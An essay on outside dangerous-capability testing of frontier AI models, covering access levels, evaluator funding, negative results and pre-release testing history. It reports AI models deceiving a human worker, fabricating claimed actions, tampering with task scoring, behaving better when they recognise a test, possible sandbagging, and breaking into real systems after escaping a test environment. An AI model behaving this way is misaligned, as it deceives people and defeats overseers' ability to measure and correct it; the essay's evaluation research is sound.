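# Outside testing of frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities: access, disclosure and the publication of negative results

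## What outside testing is for and who does it

Frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, test those models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a person make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Since OpenAI prepared GPT-4 for release in early 2023, developers have also let some outside organisations, private and governmental, run their own tests, often before release. The developer decides whom to invite and mostly decides how much the testers see and what they may publish.

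Developers still run most evaluations themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, covers 519 evaluations from 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Developers ran 68% of them in-house. Outside testing is voluntary, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), few developers take part and most tests examine only the model, not the developer's security or management.

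### Thresholds and the release decision

METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do, prototyped an arrangement in which a developer plans its safeguards before testing a model and scales them to the capability the tests measure. This is stricter than deciding what to do after seeing the scores. Many developers have since adopted policies on this pattern. The policies center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back the model.

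The reason to set a threshold early is that nobody yet has a finished product and a launch date to defend. A threshold also keeps precautions roughly proportionate to the danger, since a model far below it can be released with ordinary protections. But developers write thresholds in words, so somebody has to judge whether a given test score means a model has crossed one.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company checked its claims about uplift before launching ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Uplift is the gain in a person's ability to do a harmful task that comes from using a model. OpenAI gave a panel of experts a helpful-only model (one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests) and had them try biological scenarios they devised themselves. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared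 with a novice. OpenAI included their scores in its assessment for both launches, but it had to use its own judgment to decide what they implied about whether a threshold had been reached.

OpenAI's process for getting from test to decision is fairly well documented. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, quotes the relevant passages of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework. Staff first run "scalable evaluations", tests that can be repeated often, in each category of danger the company tracks. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body. If the group wants firmer evidence of whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can ask for a "Deep Dive", which may include laboratory studies, sessions in which experts probe the model, or assessments by outside evaluators.

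Under its written policy, OpenAI brings in outsiders late and only if it decides that a release warrants it. Even then, it promises to work with them only "when available and feasible". The graders gave OpenAI 25% for third-party replication of its evaluations. In practice, OpenAI has done more than it promised. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, deception, planning for laboratory work and offensive hacking. But OpenAI could stop this additional testing more quietly than it could withdraw a promise.

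### Why developers invite outsiders, and why they hesitate

One reason for outside testing is that outsiders may have expertise the developer lacks. An AI company does not normally employ many virologists, and a team that has spent years building tests of virology knowledge will probably build better ones than a machine-learning engineer would. But sometimes the developer has more of the relevant expertise. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case. The company judged that few organisations outside the major laboratories had the infrastructure or skill to repeat this, so it asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. Their comments changed the final procedure, but reviewers depend on the information the developer gives them.

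Independence is the more obvious reason. A developer that has spent heavily on a model has an interest in finding it comfortably below every threshold, though that finding may well be right. OpenAI itself gives "blind spots" and self-confirmation as reasons to bring in others. *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, a fundraising appeal by Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, says more bluntly that society cannot rely on developers "to grade their own homework".

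The public has more reason to believe a finding that someone other than the developer has checked. This credibility also benefits the developer, but it can be undeserved, because an evaluator's name in a system card reassures readers whether or not the evaluator saw enough to justify reassurance. METR, for example, stated that nobody should regard it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It described those early exercises as informal pilots or research collaborations, with no formal expectation that they would inform the release decision.

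Developers are cautious about outside testing partly because an unreleased model is a trade secret and a helpful-only version would be dangerous in the wrong hands. By default, OpenAI gives assessors the models it intends for public or production use. It grants deeper access, under strict security, when a safety question requires it. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving it. Outside testing also takes staff time. During the gpt-oss review, which lasted several weeks, employees shared records of test runs, explained the training method and worked through recommendations.

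These worries help explain why access has stayed narrow. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, and developers began to address this gap in autumn 2026 by letting evaluators work inside their companies.

### The evaluators and their money

METR, formerly ARC Evals, concentrates on how far AI agents can act on their own and speed up AI research. Its list of evaluations runs from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and includes the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which it tested without any company's involvement. Most of its funding comes from donors, including foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations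 from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free model time that the companies provide. Refusing the money makes hiring harder, because METR has to compete with frontier laboratories for staff, as its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*.

Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. It tested OpenAI's o1 before release and reports that it ran evaluations for all major laboratories in 2025. Its early funding was philanthropic and included a grant of $2,178,700 listed in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and that investors had funded a new arm to sell tools for monitoring AI agents. Philanthropy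 still supports its governance work and some of its research. Apollo reserved board seats for directors independent of the company and its funders. This is a sensible precaution because Apollo plans to sell first to companies at the frontier of building or using agents, and some of them may be companies whose models it tests.

SecureBio works on biological risks and built the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that OpenAI has used in outside assessments. Philanthropic donors have paid for at least part of its work. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* describes a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to measure how well a group of experts working together would do on that test. SoGive's *Call notes with SecureBio*, from January 2024, mentions that Founders Pledge, an adviser to donors, was recommending SecureBio.

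Transluce builds tools that use AI to examine other AI systems. When it tested OpenAI's o3 before release, it found that the model persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for the user. Transluce set a fundraising target of $11 million for one year and put its earned revenue at about 20% of its funding. Its clients have included the European AI Office.

The two main government bodies have very different resources. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before release. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the British government promised it an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

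Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets about an eighth as much. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts its funding at $10 million for fiscal 2026, unchanged for three years. A House bill would double that, and the bill's sponsor thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), from CAISI's parent institute, NIST, includes a plan to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027.

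CAISI may have worse problems than money. In June 2026 administration officials told it to stop issuing public reports, though it kept testing models internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Neither the frontier companies nor anyone in the federal government has a legal duty to act on its findings, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government's export controls took them offline, but the tests seem to have had little effect on the decision to impose them. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November 2026 the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent director, and officials had recently asked its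 staff to report informally to a White House office.

None of these funding arrangements makes an evaluator fully independent. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. That rules out the crudest kind of pressure, but an evaluator that wants to test the next model still needs another invitation. This is as true of METR, which takes no fee, as it is of paid evaluators. A government institute has less to fear from displeasing a developer, but CAISI's year shows how exposed it can be to its own government. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the money behind outside testing to a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and finds that developers fund some of the evaluators that test their models.

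### What a test can find

A test score depends on both the model and how hard the testers worked to get its best performance. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and they do it with better prompts, tools or further training.

In a hypothetical, harmless example, an evaluator gives a model 20 faulty computer programs to repair. The model repairs two when it can only answer in text, and nine when it can also run the programs and read the error messages. The evaluator then trains the model further on several thousand similar repairs, excluding the original 20, and it repairs 16 of the 20. This last step is capability-enhancing training, which is further training intended to show how far a model's performance on a task can be raised.

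It is debatable whether that training uncovered an ability or created one, but for assessing danger, this matters less than how much work the training takes. If a few days of work take a model from two repairs to 16, then anyone able to train the model can probably do the same, and the first score is a serious underestimate of what its release makes possible. Many people can train an open-weight model such as gpt-oss.

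When a test is for a dangerous capability, a positive result means that the test found it. One convincing demonstration can be enough, even if people still dispute whether the capability crosses a threshold. A negative result means that the test did not find the capability or uplift in question. It carries weight only if the test had a fair chance of finding it, which depends partly on statistics and partly on elicitation. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. An inconclusive result can look exactly like a negative one on paper, because the model fails in both cases. Two repairs out of 20 without tools is weak evidence of the model's limits, but the same score would be much stronger evidence if the model had been given tools and serious training.

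The GPT-4 pilot was inconclusive in this sense. The Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent organisation, had access to several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune them (train them further). It never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote in its system card that the center would have to test the released model, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky capabilities. The testers had also signed a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to share their findings outside the company.

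The same pilot raised questions that developers and evaluators still argue over. They disagree about how much of a model, and of the company developing it, evaluators get to see, what evaluators may say afterwards, and who can stop them from saying it. They also disagree about how much a reader can conclude from a finding of "no danger" without knowing how hard the evaluators tried or what the developer kept them from trying.

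## What access consists of and how it limits a finding

An evaluator's access to a model may be little more than a customer account, or it may include watching the model's internal activity as it works. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three aspects of access: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. A developer can provide a lot of one and little of another, and more of one only partly makes up for less of the others. For example, some hidden behaviours are still hard to find by typing prompts, even with a complete description of the training data.

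### Access to the model

With the filtered public interface, an evaluator sees what a customer sees. If the model refuses a dangerous question, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have answered. Classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts and answers, may block the exchange. Query limits can also leave too few results for reliable statistics. And if the evaluator gets this access only after release, any dangerous capability is already available to the public.

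A helpful-only model has no refusal training, so if it fails a task, it is more likely to lack the ability. The developer can also switch off the classifiers and supply checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model from different points in training. Charnock and colleagues class all of this as black-box access, because the evaluator still sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

They put the raw chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer, in the same class. It can show why an attempt failed. If a model stops during a hacking exercise and reports that it could not continue, its chain of thought may show that it was stuck, that it chose not to go on, or that one of the evaluator's tools was broken. If a tool was broken, the evaluator should fix it and run the exercise again before recording a failure.

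Grey-box access gives evaluators a limited view of the model's workings. It includes fine-tuning, which lets them train the model on their own examples and find abilities that prompts alone don't bring out. It also includes log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text and so help evaluators detect rare successes. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question one time in 100, an evaluator who collects 50 answers has about a 60% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can read the 1% directly. This works less well for a task with hundreds of steps, where no single probability gives the chance of success.

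White-box access is full access to a model's internals. Evaluators can read and change its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and can use gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output. They can also choose the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. These tools let them look for signs that the model represents something internally that it doesn't write down, and uncover behaviour that prompting misses. The evidence for this comes mostly from open-weight models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

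### Information and time

Evaluators need to know about a model's training data as well as the model itself. A developer might tell them only which topics it excluded from the data and which dual-use topics (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes) it included. It could also estimate how much dual-use material got past its filters, or let evaluators search the data under supervision. An evaluator who knows that a developer removed most virology papers has a plausible explanation for a low virology score, and a reason to check whether retraining on a few papers would raise it.

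Details of the finished product also affect what a test finds. A model may refuse to answer because of its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, can considerably change the same model's performance. An evaluator whose scaffolding is worse than the developer's will probably underestimate what the product can do.

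Developers can also share their own test results. At a minimum, they can give a yes-or-no assurance, as OpenAI did when it told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A description of methods and sample sizes is more useful. Full reports and transcripts would let evaluators judge whether a low score came from the model or from too little effort in testing. Disclosure about safeguards has a similar range, from a list of safeguards to direct access to the filters and their training data.

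The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators mostly rely on existing tests and basic prompting, and seldom have time to build new tests or repeat ones that broke. More time allows both, but it may delay the release, and the developer may change the model so much during testing that the evaluators' version no longer resembles the released one.

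Evaluators with log-probabilities can save some time because they need fewer samples. More documents may not help if nobody has time to read them.

### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these aspects into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each includes everything in the level below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only model, chain of thought, option to switch off classifiers | Adds fine-tuning, control over how the model samples its answers, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Adds full activations and gradients, training with a custom loss function, full access to classifiers |
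| Training data | Topics included and excluded, domains covered by safety training | Same as AL1 | Detailed contents and how the developer selected them |
| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Adds tool configurations and sampling settings | Adds design of the scaffolding |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List, design and performance figures | Same as AL1 | Adds filter thresholds, safety datasets and staff access rules |
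| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Possible use | Minor updates, models with low risk | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues argue that AL2 is "clearly within reach" of frontier developers today. They think it is unlikely to create significant security risks, and that existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle the remaining risks. There are also precedents for such access. Developers have at various times let outsiders fine-tune models, adjust sampling and see log-probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes details of their safeguards.

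This is good evidence that each part is feasible, but weaker evidence that a developer could provide all of them together for every major release, since the precedents come from different companies and years. The paper relies on public information, so it may have missed arrangements that developers kept private. Even AL1 requires 20 business days, about four times what the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got.

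Actual arrangements don't always fit one level. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. That is AL1 access in the table, but the companies also described how they used and monitored AI internally, which the levels hardly cover.

### What follows when an evaluator fails

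Evaluators usually want to know what harm somebody else could do with a model. Their failure to elicit a dangerous capability is good evidence about another person only if they had at least as much access, skill and time as that person would have.

How much an evaluator learns from a negative result depends on how likely the test was to miss the capability. Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a certain attacker could get a dangerous capability out of a model. Suppose also that the test never gives a false alarm and has a probability *m* of missing the capability if it is there. After a negative result, the probability that the attacker could get the capability is *m*/(1 + *m*). If the test misses one time in ten, the probability falls to about 9%. If it misses eight times in ten, it falls only to about 44%. The value of *m* also depends on the attacker, because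 a test that would find what one attacker could get out of the model may miss what a more capable attacker could.

A hypothetical evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into computer networks. The developer gives the evaluator access to a helpful-only version and its chain of thought for 20 business days, but does not allow fine-tuning. The evaluator gives the model ordinary security tools and 30 simulated networks, and it breaks into none of them.

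The evaluator's lack of success on all 30 networks is fairly strong evidence that an ordinary user would fail too, since the user has to deal with refusals and filters that the evaluator didn't face, but it isn't proof. Even if the 30 networks were a fair sample, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%, and a patient user can try more than 30 times. Users also have months after release to build better scaffolding, and some will know more about networks than the evaluator does.

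The result remains useful for judging what a user could do after finding a way to remove the refusals, because the helpful-only model is a reasonable stand-in for what that user has. It would have been close to useless if the evaluator had tested only the public version, because refusals alone could explain 30 failures. It is also much less useful if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, because the user can then train the model, which the evaluator could not do. According to Charnock and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum recommends that evaluators get fine-tuning access whenever users have it.

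Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without filters, query limits or a deadline. A thief working for a government may also have a team of engineers and enough computing power to train the model on thousands of examples of network intrusion. The evaluator has shown only that the model fails without this training. To learn much about what the thief could do with the model, the evaluator would need at least to fine-tune it, with a budget that bears some relation to the thief's. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can also use the model without filters, query limits or a deadline.

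*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes OpenAI's caveats about the GPT-4 pilot, which follow the same reasoning. Evaluators can't match every attacker, but it would be unreasonable to ignore their work until they do. They can increase their effort in stages and track the score. If a week of fine-tuning raises it from zero to one network out of 30, and three more weeks add nothing, a thief would probably also find it hard to improve the model's score.

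Unlike a negative result, a positive result obtained with limited access also applies to people with greater access. If an evaluator can elicit a dangerous capability through the public interface, someone who stole the model's weights could too. But if the evaluator succeeds only after heavy fine-tuning, that doesn't show that an ordinary user could.

### When the model recognises the test

So far I have assumed that a model performs in a test as it would elsewhere.

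Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and adapt its behaviour, undermines that assumption. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, reports that recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all speculated during evaluations that they were being tested.

OpenAI's o3 behaved better when its reasoning mentioned a test. Apollo and OpenAI found this by editing the model's reasoning. When they removed its thoughts about evaluation, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts instead, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with standard black-box access could not have run this experiment, because it requires writing into the model's chain of thought.

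Reading the chain of thought isn't enough either, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for this unspoken awareness in its Mythos Preview model using probes, which are simple detectors trained on activations, and a tool that puts activations into words. The model's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness 0.8% of the time, while the internal methods found unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

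Apollo bases its case for white-box access on results like these. It argues that safety training may teach models to hide their reasoning, and that activations are harder to disguise than written output. It therefore wants evaluators to have access to activations as well as raw chains of thought, fine-tuning and models with fewer safeguards. If a developer can reduce a model's evaluation awareness for its own tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent tool. More generally, it thinks they should get whatever access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it.

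The demand for equal access seems hard to rebut on scientific grounds, because Anthropic's figures depend on how well its detectors work, and outsiders can't check that without similar access. But Apollo goes further than its evidence when it says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. The o3 experiment covers one model, and Anthropic found only "some" increase in certain behaviours. Apollo also has a professional interest in the question, since it specialises in detecting deception.

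Most of this evidence concerns how a model tends to behave. In a dangerous capability evaluation, the corresponding worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A sandbagging model could fail all 30 of the hypothetical network exercises and then help a real user whose request doesn't look like a test. The evaluator would then have learned less about the model's abilities than the user did, despite having more access. Fine-tuning may bring out the hidden ability, and probes may detect the underperformance, but neither is guaranteed to work.

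By September 2026, Apollo Research was asking for more than white-box access. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final checkpoint isn't enough: the model may recognize that it is being evaluated, serious risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

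### What deeper access costs

Developers have sensible reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators access. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and anyone who steals the weights gets the model without paying for the training. Even access to log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

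Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to match kinds of access to kinds of risk. Their report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, had support from Google and drew on 39 experts. They rate a risk as high when the access is a main route to the harm and low when it contributes only indirectly.

Every kind of access carries some risk in their matrix. Even plain querying gets a medium rating for model theft, because someone can train an imitation on a model's answers. Reading a model's internals gets a high rating for theft and accidental exposure. Changing the internals is the most dangerous overall, since this access could let an intruder plant hidden behaviour or remove safety controls. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open too long make all these risks worse.

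The ratings are expert judgments, and the paper describes them as indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the real cases it cites did not involve evaluators. In one of the closest cases, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in 2023, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

The claim that AL2 is safe enough to offer now is in some tension with Hurel and colleagues' risk ratings, because AL2 includes fine-tuning, which they count as a way of changing a model's internals, their riskiest category. But much of that danger depends on where the changed model goes. If evaluators train an isolated copy on the developer's servers and the developer deletes it afterwards, the evaluators can't corrupt the version that customers use, though someone could still misuse the copy while it exists. Hurel and colleagues recommend isolated fine-tuning,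 so the two papers may disagree less about what developers should do than their risk ratings suggest.

Hurel and colleagues use the same access-level labels as Charnock and colleagues, AL1 to AL3, but put raw chains of thought and system prompts in AL2 instead of AL1. A developer that promised "AL1 access" could therefore mean access with or without them.

Evaluators have to protect whatever they receive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its output. Most of METR's services accept logins only from approved devices. Staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. They also learn to avoid less obvious leaks, such as writing calendar entries that give something away, betting on prediction markets,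 or denying that METR has access to a particular model, which can let listeners work out by elimination which models it does have.

METR published this description in February 2026. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that held a METR key for public models. A flaw in the researcher's application switched off the login check, and an attacker took the key. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks, which the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use so much computing, and the key had no spending limit.

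In May, attackers scanned METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their credentials. Around the same time, METR accidentally left a database of unpublished evaluation data open to queries through its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but someone had included output from sensitive models by mistake. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR (2026) found no sign that the attackers had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

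METR called both incidents near-misses, which seems fair. In March the internal barrier worked, since the researcher involved had no access to sensitive models and the stolen key therefore gave no access to them. In May the barrier had already failed, because sensitive output was in the wrong database, and METR depended partly on the right person finding the flaw. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and tightened its rules on keeping credentials outside its own infrastructure.

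Evaluators can also cause harm to third parties. In incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its models broke into real computer systems after reaching the internet through a misconfigured outside test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that Anthropic had removed the models' cyber safeguards for the evaluation. More access to such models gives evaluators better evidence, but it also makes mistakes in their test environments more dangerous.

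Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the most sensitive material on their own systems. Evaluators can run many grey-box and some white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that limit what each party can see, might eventually allow more, but they are still cumbersome for large computations. Developers can also keep documents in a supervised reading room and set temporary accounts to close automatically when the work ends. These precautions are routine in other industries, though the developer's staff need time to set them up.

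Having evaluators work on company hardware also protects sensitive material, because whatever stays on those machines is out of reach of anyone who breaks into the evaluators' own servers. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so it lets evaluators examine the material and report their conclusions.

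## How developers have shared models before release

Outsiders have tested at least a dozen frontier models before release since 2022, but the published accounts are rarely complete and are weakest on how long testing lasted. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen lists the testing times disclosed in system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, which miclchen spot-checked and corrected, and miclchen advises readers to consult the original documents for verified figures. The list omits tests whose length was not disclosed, so it may not be representative.

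### GPT-4 and Claude

In August 2022, about seven months before launching GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it. One group it recruited, ARC Evals (later METR), wanted to know whether the model could keep itself running without human help by copying itself to new computers and acquiring money and other resources.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC Evals put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. The researchers then tested whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money, could earn more and set up further copies. They also tried smaller tasks, such as installing an open-source language model on a new server. In one, GPT-4 persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep machines out) by claiming to have a vision impairment.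 It did much worse at the larger task of earning money and copying itself, and ARC Evals judged the versions it had tested ineffective at replicating on their own.

ARC Evals could not fine-tune these early versions, and it did not have the final version before release. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), the team compared an early version with the one OpenAI released, and the released version completed a few more of the pilot tasks. Exam questions might not have revealed this difference. When OpenAI gave GPT-4 a set of multiple-choice exams before and after training it on human feedback, the average score rose only from 73.7% to 74.0%.

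Much less is public about the Claude pilot, which took place around the same time. Anthropic later said that working with the evaluators had required "significant science and engineering support". Someone involved remembered mostly mundane problems: Anthropic was rebuilding the system it used to run its models, the testers needed the model to stay available and answer quickly, and both organisations were growing so fast that their contacts kept changing.

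METR says that it lacked the access it needed to evaluate either model properly in these informal pilots.

### The thin year that followed

In 2024 a blogger who tracked AI companies' safety practices looked for later examples of developers sharing models before release and found very few. METR appeared to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. British government press releases had reported that developers would share models with the UK institute before release, but the blogger could not trace this to any specific commitment. The only recent case the blogger found of a developer giving a dedicated evaluator early access was Google DeepMind's minimal sharing with the UK institute.

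For Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google gave outside groups a February 2024 checkpoint for "a number of weeks", according to miclchen. Google paid the groups, which came from universities, civil society and business. Some worked full-time and others one to three days a week. They could use the model only through a chat window or a programming interface, but they could turn its safety filters down or off.

The term "red-teaming" causes some of the confusion over how much outside testing took place. A developer may invite a virologist to spend perhaps ten hours trying to get something dangerous out of a model, or a specialist evaluator may bring tests that took thousands of hours to build, and system cards can describe both as external testing. OpenAI's outside red-teamers, for instance, had access to versions of GPT-4o starting in early March 2024, about two and a half months before its launch in May.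 METR's report on GPT-4o, which describes a more systematic evaluation, came out in August, almost three months after the launch.

### The government institutes

On 29 August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and its British counterpart also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Either company could therefore give the institute little time to test a model, or a version that was hard to work with, without breaking the law.

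The first model the two institutes tested jointly under these arrangements was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* says METR also assessed the model. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says the institutes had access for "a limited period" but doesn't give the number of days. The institutes shared their findings with Anthropic before the release and published a summary four weeks after it.

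The US and UK institutes compared the new model with its predecessor, OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. It solved 13 of the US institute's 40 public hacking challenges (32.5%), while the best of the other models solved 14 (35%). On the UK institute's easier, "apprentice"-level hacking tasks, the new model scored 36%, against 29% for the next best. When asked to improve machine-learning programs, it achieved an average of 57% of the best human improvement, against 48% for the next best model.

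In biology, the US institute found that the model did significantly worse than human experts on most sets of research questions. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, its scores rose and sometimes exceeded the experts'. The UK institute also tested biology but did not publish its findings. Both institutes tested the model's safeguards and found that users could get around them, as they could with other models.

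OpenAI's o1 came next, in December 2024. The US institute had help from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and two other federal bodies. The version the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so they adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* warns that a version better at using tools might score higher on many of the tests. The institutes made no claims about any other version, including the one OpenAI released to customers, if it differed.

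The o1 model solved 45% of the 40 public hacking challenges, including three cryptography problems that no other model solved. It solved 36% of the UK institute's apprentice-level tasks, ten percentage points below the best other model. The institutes judged it roughly on par with existing models overall, except in cryptography.

The institutes compared o1 with the same four models that appeared in the Claude report, but the scores of those four models had changed. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 57% at improving machine-learning programs in the first report, while the best of the four averaged only 49% in the second. On the apprentice-level hacking tasks, none of the four scored above 36% in the first report, but one reached 46% in the second. NIST describes the tests in the same terms both times and gives no reason for the changes. The institutes may have altered the software around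 the models, or some of the change may have been chance. Changes of eight to ten points are as large as many of the differences between models in the two reports. NIST called the findings preliminary, citing limited time and resources.

### METR's complaint about time

METR's tests between August 2024 and early 2025 were short. It had 12 days to test o1-mini and six to test o1-preview, with a deadline of 9 September 2024 for both, three days before their release. METR found that neither did better than the best public model it had already tested, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". In early 2025 it had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week.

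METR complained about how little time it had to test o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's statement that it had tested the models "in a relatively short time" and used only simple scaffolds. METR expected that more elicitation would produce higher scores. It added that testing a model's capabilities before release was not enough by itself to manage risk.

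OpenAI's system card for the two models lists 15 days of work by METR, while METR's own report lists three weeks. The figures agree if OpenAI counted working days. METR had less time with GPT-4.5, so its complaint was that a good evaluation needs more time, not that OpenAI had given it unusually little. OpenAI also shared some of its internal results and helped METR interpret METR's own results.

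METR measured the "time horizon" of o3 and o4-mini, which is the length of task a model completes successfully half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The time horizon was about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini, longer than for any other public model METR had tested. METR also found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts. In one exercise, where the task was to speed up a program, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in five of 24 runs.

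METR did not think these results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. It saw no sign in o3's outputs that the model was deliberately hiding its abilities, but acknowledged that outputs alone might not have revealed this. It recommended testing models during development and analyzing their internal reasoning more closely for greater assurance.

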